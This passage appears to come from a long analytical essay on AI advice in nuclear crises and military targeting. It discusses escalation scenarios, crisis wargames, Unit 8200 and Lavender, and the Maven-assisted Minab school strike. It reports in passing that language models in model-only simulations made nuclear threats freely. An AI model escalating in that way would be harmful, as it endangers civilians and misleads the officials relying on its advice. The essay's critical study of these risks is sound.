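2. It could misread an adversary's intent. When the United States struck Iran in 2025, Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in a way designed to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised this as restraint. Johnson thinks a model might have labelled it as aggression, removing the ambiguity that mattered most.
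3. Its forecasts could fulfil themselves. One side's AI predicts an attack, the government raises its alert level, the other side sees the alert as a threat and prepares its own forces, and the AI takes those preparations as proof.

Johnson illustrates these ideas with two fictional scenarios, written with the help of language models. In one, set in 2028, an American system called Starfire estimates an 82% chance that China will strike Guam or Okinawa. American forces disperse their aircraft. A Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91%, and China mobilises its missile brigades. Starfire then raises its estimate to 95%. In the other, set in 2029, Indian and Pakistani systems misread each other's precautions.

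Raising Starfire's estimate of an attack from 82% to 95% means raising the odds from about 4.6 to 1 to 19 to 1. That is justified only if China was about four times as likely to mobilise if it was planning an attack as if it was not. But American forces had just dispersed, and China might well have mobilised in response even if it had no plan to attack. If it was equally likely to mobilise either way, the mobilisation is no evidence of a plan, and the estimate should have stayed at 82%.

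The stories are not evidence that any of this would happen. The officers who doubt Starfire lose the argument because Johnson wrote the scene that way. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, also relies mainly on theory to argue that AI advice will push nuclear decisions towards aggression by speeding them up and creating illusions of certainty. Rautenbach (2025) writes in *Play to prevent* that much of what people think they know about the subject rests on theory and historical analogy.

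### How far the games support Johnson

The games best support the claim that AI can make people misread intent. In Tao's experiment, the flawless AI's last warning raised participants' own estimates of the risk as well as their launch rate, so many of them seem to have believed the warning and not just acted on it. But one earlier failure by the AI was enough to prevent this effect, and Carnegie's experts questioned the AI before trusting it. The players in Pogrebna and Paul's simulation already tended to assume the worst of an adversary, and they treated conciliatory gestures as tricks before they saw any AI output. AI may therefore strengthen a hostile reading of events more often than it creates one.

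People may also misread a rival who uses AI. Carnegie's players found it hard to interpret Chinese moves when they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen them. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for accidental American deaths when the adversary's weapon used AI than when only a human operator was involved. Yet knowing that a rival uses AI may not change much overall. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes randomised crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. What the players knew about the rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy.

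The evidence on whether AI makes escalation seem normal is weaker and mixed. In simulations played only by models, such as Payne's, the models made nuclear threats freely. Given the same indicators as people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the risk of attack higher in three of Tao's five crises. But in *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a Taiwan game by the National Security Institute at George Mason University, the human version of the American National Security Council repeatedly escalated while the AI version tried to limit the confrontation, so advice from that AI would have made restraint seem normal.

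Neither result tests Johnson's claim that repeatedly seeing such scenarios changes planners' sense of what is possible. Such a change would take months or years, and the games lasted hours at most. Someone could test the claim by giving two groups of military planners different AI-generated scenarios over a year and comparing the plans they write.

No game has tested whether forecasts can be self-fulfilling. In Tao's game, the outcomes were fixed, so North Korea could not react to participants. NSI's game had a live opponent, and its result suggests that calm advice can also provoke an attack. The team playing China backed down when it faced the aggressive human council but attacked the Kinmen and Matsu islands when it faced the cautious AI council. NSI thinks the AI council's avoidance of confrontation may have encouraged the attack, though the players on the China team were Americans and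 may have acted as Americans would.

The closest thing to a self-fulfilling forecast on record comes from Vietnam, where poor HES grades led to bombing and bombing led to poorer grades. Planners had months to notice the cycle, but nobody measured it until decades later. More time would not have been enough without someone assigned to look for it. Two AI systems watching each other's forces could repeat a cycle like this several times in an afternoon.

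Researchers could test this by having two human teams play against each other, each with an AI adviser, and secretly raising one adviser's estimate of the risk of attack. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, the other team should mobilise more often, and its adviser's estimate should rise without any tampering. Rautenbach argues for simplified games that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, which would provide enough cases to measure such an effect. Recruiting enough experienced players for both sides would be expensive. A model could play the opponent instead, and *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) evaluates an Arctic crisis game that works this way. But the game would then show how a machine responds to an alert, and a frightened government might respond differently.

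## Evidence from AI systems in military and intelligence use

No public record shows a leader relying on an AI crisis assessment during a nuclear crisis, though a government that had done so would probably keep it secret. But armies and intelligence agencies have used other kinds of AI in real wars, and journalists and former officials have described what happened to the people around those systems. Unlike the players in a crisis game, these people had careers at stake, and their mistakes killed civilians.

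### Unit 8200 before the Hamas attack

Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence division, collects and analyses intercepted communications. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, had earlier written a book arguing that AI could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages within five years. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, describes what the unit did next.

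The unit cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. By 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, 60% of the unit's staff had engineering or technical jobs, twice as many as a decade earlier. If that means their share rose from 30% to 60%, everyone else's fell from 70% to 40%, and the unit would have had to grow by three-quarters to keep as many linguists and other analysts as before.

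The software was worse at some tasks than the people it replaced. According to The Washington Post, an internal audit found that some Arabic-language tools misinterpreted important slang, and an audit of one tool found it less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the system could not tell those calls from calls about fruit.

Senior commanders could not allow for such weaknesses, because their reports did not state whether a finding came from software or from a person. One former official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew. Suppose the error variance is 1 for a commander, 1 for a human analyst and 4 for the software. Under the formula for warranted weight, the commander should give the analyst's estimate a weight of 0.5 and the software's a weight of 0.2. If half the findings come from each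 source and none is labelled, the average error variance is 2.5, and the best single weight is 1 / (1 + 2.5), or 0.29. The commander then gives the software too much weight and the analyst too little, even without any bias towards machines.

Junior analysts also used to be free to go over their bosses' heads and warn senior commanders. Two former senior military leaders told the Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning", and that this erosion was a significant reason why the attack surprised Israel. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans to break through the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

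### The belief that Hamas was deterred

In *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again*, Harding (2024), a former CIA analyst, puts most of the blame for the failure to foresee Hamas's attack on a fixed belief. Israeli officials generally thought that Hamas would rather get rich and rule Gaza than attack Israel. They took its military exercises as a sign of what it wanted to do, not what it could do. A similar belief had misled Israeli intelligence before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, when AI played no part.

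Weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 itself described a Hamas exercise that rehearsed storming an Israeli base, and reported that Hamas planned to take 200 to 250 hostages, close to the 251 it took. A noncommissioned officer, whom Israeli reports call only "V", wrote three warnings in six months about exercises that simulated raids on civilians and soldiers, but a senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. But army sources told Israel's public broadcaster that the unit never sent the hostage report to the highest officials, and that a junior officer who recognised its importance on 1 October discussed it only with other juniors.

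V's case is hard to blame on AI. She put her judgement in writing, and a senior officer considered it and did not believe it. Like Kattenburg in 1963, she got a hearing but lacked the standing to overturn an accepted view. No account suggests that a program had produced a contrary forecast. The reorganisation is a more likely cause of the loss of Arabic specialists and of access to commanders. But nobody has shown that better linguists or an earlier meeting would have changed the commanders' minds, and former commanders may want to blame a successor's reforms. The belief in deterrence probably caused the failure, and the AI programme probably made that belief harder to correct.

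The case closely matches the worry about crowding out, because an intelligence service used software to replace people who knew the adversary's language. It is weaker evidence about unearned authority. The unit's tools found targets and scored individuals, and no report describes one that wrote an assessment of Hamas's intentions.

The war that followed is more relevant to authority. A program called Lavender gave people in Gaza a percentage score for how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. According to the Post's sources, the army reduced this to one when the war began, and at times soldiers checked only that the target was male. The army says that an officer must approve every recommendation and that its tools have made targeting more accurate. If the sources are right, Lavender's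 influence grew while its accuracy stayed the same. That would not have required anyone to become more impressed by the program, because commanders wanted more targets and checking took time.

### Maven and the war on Iran

American commanders used a similar system in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications in a single picture of the battlefield. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it also identifies which unit is best placed to attack a target and suggests weapons and a line of attack. Officers had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems. According to Baker, who writes the newsletter Artificial Bureaucracy, three clicks now turn a point on the map into a formal detection, and the target then moves across columns on the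 screen from one stage of approval to the next.

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. In July the commander of the campaign, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November, O'Connor reported. The White House's total may well be more accurate than the Air Force's count of trucks in Laos, but it too measures effort rather than the effect on the enemy's ability or will to continue.

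### The school in Minab

On the war's first day, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian state media reported 182.

The Minab school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that showed a single compound, and images from 2016 that showed a fence and a separate entrance for the school. A 2018 image showed painted walls and a football pitch. The official American target database still listed the site as military.

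An analyst noted in 2019 that the site had become a school, according to Katrina Manson's report in The Wall Street Journal (2026). The analyst entered the note in a digital system that had no link to the target database, so it never reached commanders. Others reviewed the site repeatedly in later years but did not change the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and has to be updated by hand, and the Pentagon is years behind schedule in replacing it.

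Maven used the old entry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the military's internal review. They said that Maven's recommendations for the first day included the site, and that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, trusted those recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars.

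Some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter whose headline goes further than the Bloomberg findings it relays. When Maven flagged nothing, these staff assumed that the entry had passed a check, but the lack of a flag is reassuring only if the system would have flagged a problem.

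Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts prompting staff to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials bypassed them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program, or if they concerned an entry's age and staff were relying on Maven to detect errors in its contents.

The Pentagon has not published an official report, which could settle this. In March, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported a preliminary finding that the US was responsible, and officials told the paper that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. An Air Force general from outside Central Command led a fuller investigation, and the command received the findings in April. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported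 that leaders had still not ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike. By October, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. The elections took place on 3 November, and the findings were still secret on 26 November. Public knowledge of Maven's part therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software or a rival office.

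### Whether speed removed the doubters

Baker argues that the school was destroyed because of a bureaucratic change that began long before the war. An organisation that runs on formal rules depends on people who notice when the rules do not fit a case, but it cannot admit this because its authority rests on appearing to follow the rules. Targeting staff used to exercise that judgement in meetings, in arguments and when comparing information from different systems. Reformers saw all of this as delay and removed it. Maven's screen still showed the stages of approval as columns, but staff had fewer chances to point out that a building looked odd. Nobody searched for the school, although it was on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings.

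Baker's best evidence is a study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe. British officers led some shifts in the American-run air operations centre. They worked under stricter rules and reconsidered risks before approving a strike. On several occasions, the officer in charge stopped the operation from moving too quickly. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the officers' caution from that of the stricter rules, but under either explanation somebody had the authority to slow the operation.

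The argument about speed is weaker for Minab. In 2024 the Army's goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would give each member of a team of twenty 72 seconds per decision. The war's first day was much slower, with a thousand targets in 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. At that rate, each member of a team of twenty would have had nearly half an hour per target, enough time to check a map. The work may have arrived in bursts, and nobody has published how many people reviewed the list, so the time per target could have been far shorter. But haste that day cannot explain why analysts who looked at the site in quieter years failed to correct the entry.

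The older, slower process did not guarantee that anyone would question a target either. In 2003 Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, and none killed its intended target. Baker blames speed for this as well, because it was the fastest targeting the United States had done until then. The failed strikes also suggest that a staff of 2,000 can share a mistake. At Minab, a slower bureaucracy had made an error and left it uncorrected for years, and speed probably removed the last chance to catch it.

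### Claude's part and the Pentagon's

Much of the public argument after the strike was about Claude, Anthropic's language model. Baker thinks this was a distraction. Maven detects and tracks targets using computer vision and software that merges sensor data, both older than today's language models. Palantir added language models in late 2024 to summarise documents and answer queries.

Klare gives Claude a larger part, writing that commanders could use the combined system to generate lists of targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and draw up new lists from damage reports, all within minutes. The two descriptions differ less than they seem to, since an officer may have asked for a ranked list by typing a query. Ranking can decide what gets hit on the first day, but the database already listed the school as a military site, and no published account shows that a language model chose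 it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reached the same view from its own sources in March.

Crootof (2026), a law professor, argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the fault lay in how the Pentagon chose targets, regardless of the software it used. She points out that the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce harm to civilians and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department abandoned the plan and eliminated the jobs. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, though ProPublica reports that the command refilled a few of the posts for the Iran campaign. According to the Bloomberg investigation, no civilian-harm specialist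 assessed the Minab site before the strike.

The crowding out here came from staff cuts, which nobody attributes to AI. The department dismissed people who checked whether targets were valid while adopting a system that produced more targets to check. Baker and Crootof therefore describe two parts of the same problem. Human Rights Watch (2026) objects to any account that treats the outcome as a blameless mistake, because the laws of war required the military to take all feasible precautions.

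After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in it. Software now does some of the questioning that people used to do, and it may do this well, since a program can check every site on a list against public maps without getting tired. But Maven still cannot correct the official database, and officers who bypassed alerts in February could bypass the new ones.

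Maven resembles an AI crisis adviser in its speed and in the trust that some staff placed in it. However, anyone could have looked up the answer to the question at Minab in a minute, whereas a leader cannot look up whether an adversary is bluffing. Maven's ability to recognise objects also does not show how well a model judges intentions. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84% overall for human analysts.

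### A doubt that did not fit the question

The United States had made a very similar error 27 years earlier without AI. In 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Baker retells the account from *Information Technology and Military Power* (2020) by Jon Lindsay, who served as a Navy intelligence officer in that war.

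During NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, its commander, General Wesley Clark, demanded 2,000 targets. The CIA proposed only one in the whole war, the headquarters of a Yugoslav government supply agency. Its analysts had a street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the location from three outdated maps. They picked a building 440 metres away that was in fact the Chinese embassy, which had recently moved there. The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities did not include it. Several reviews approved the target, but each relied on the one before, so they repeated the same error while appearing to confirm the location. Agreement among AI models that were all given the same false report would be misleading for the same reason.

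On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst telephoned headquarters to express doubts. The person who took the call asked specifically about collateral damage. The analyst could not express the doubts in those terms, and the strike went ahead. Lindsay wrote in his journal that it was "an immense error, perfectly packaged."

The analyst raised the doubt through an available channel and somebody listened, but it failed because it did not address the particular question headquarters was asking. Qualitative dissent is especially vulnerable to this because people can sense that something is wrong before they can say what. Officials who accept only one approved kind of evidence will miss such warnings whether or not a computer is involved.

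A language model might have helped if the analyst had described the vague doubt and asked what could be wrong with the target. With access to the State Department's files, the model might have found the embassy's new address. But if it could read only the military's database, it would probably have confirmed the old address in a reassuring paragraph, and the analyst might never have made the call.

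### A crisis that AI tools may have calmed

The best-known favourable case is the recent crisis between India and Pakistan. According to reports Johnson cites, analytic tools helped people recognise routine movements at Pakistani bases. It is the closest of the cases in one respect, because both sides had nuclear weapons and the danger was that one would misread the other's intent.

This case also has the weakest evidence. It rests on second-hand reports, which don't establish how much the tools changed anyone's decision. A leader might have stayed calm without them, or a human analyst might have reached the same conclusion from the same pictures.

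The reported success still makes sense because vehicle movements at a base are visible, and software can compare today's images with years of earlier ones to check whether the vehicles are following their usual pattern. People can then check the answer by looking at the images themselves. In the invented crisis, a similar tool could show that the launcher brigades leave their garrisons every spring. That would support the ambassador's belief that the adversary is bluffing, so AI could sometimes give dissenters the evidence they lack. But the tool could not show what the adversary's leaders will do if the blockade holds.

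### Language models in intelligence and nuclear command

Intelligence agencies have begun to use language models on work closer to crisis assessment. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that let analysts question simulated versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It is the closest publicly known system to an AI that a leader could ask about an adversary's intentions, but its users were analysts and nobody has published a record of its accuracy.

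+972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the Israeli army's intelligence directorate decided to build its own language model because existing ones could handle formal Arabic but not spoken dialects. The army has also used OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud service. Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists before the Hamas attack. A model that understands slang could make up for some of that loss, but it could also make it easier to argue that the unit doesn't need the specialists back.

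A government can change its language model quickly. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI within hours of barring Anthropic from military work because the company refused to let its model be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Baker notes that swapping one model for another often takes only a small change in the software's settings. Officials who had learned from experience when to distrust the old model would have to start again. Under the formula applied to Tao's experiment, an adviser with no record has an expected reliability of 0.5, however good its predecessor was. A leader who did not know about the change would trust the new model based on the old one's record.

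Governments have set some limits on AI in nuclear command. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress wrote into the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

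These commitments mainly address the fear that a machine will launch a missile. The 2022 review is the most relevant here because it covers the information that reaches the president as well as the order. Yet an official who copies a model's paragraph into a briefing still counts as a human in the loop, and Shanahan expects AI to reach nuclear decisions by this indirect route. None of the four commitments requires anyone to tell the president which sentences came from a model. Israeli commanders also lacked this information about their daily reports.
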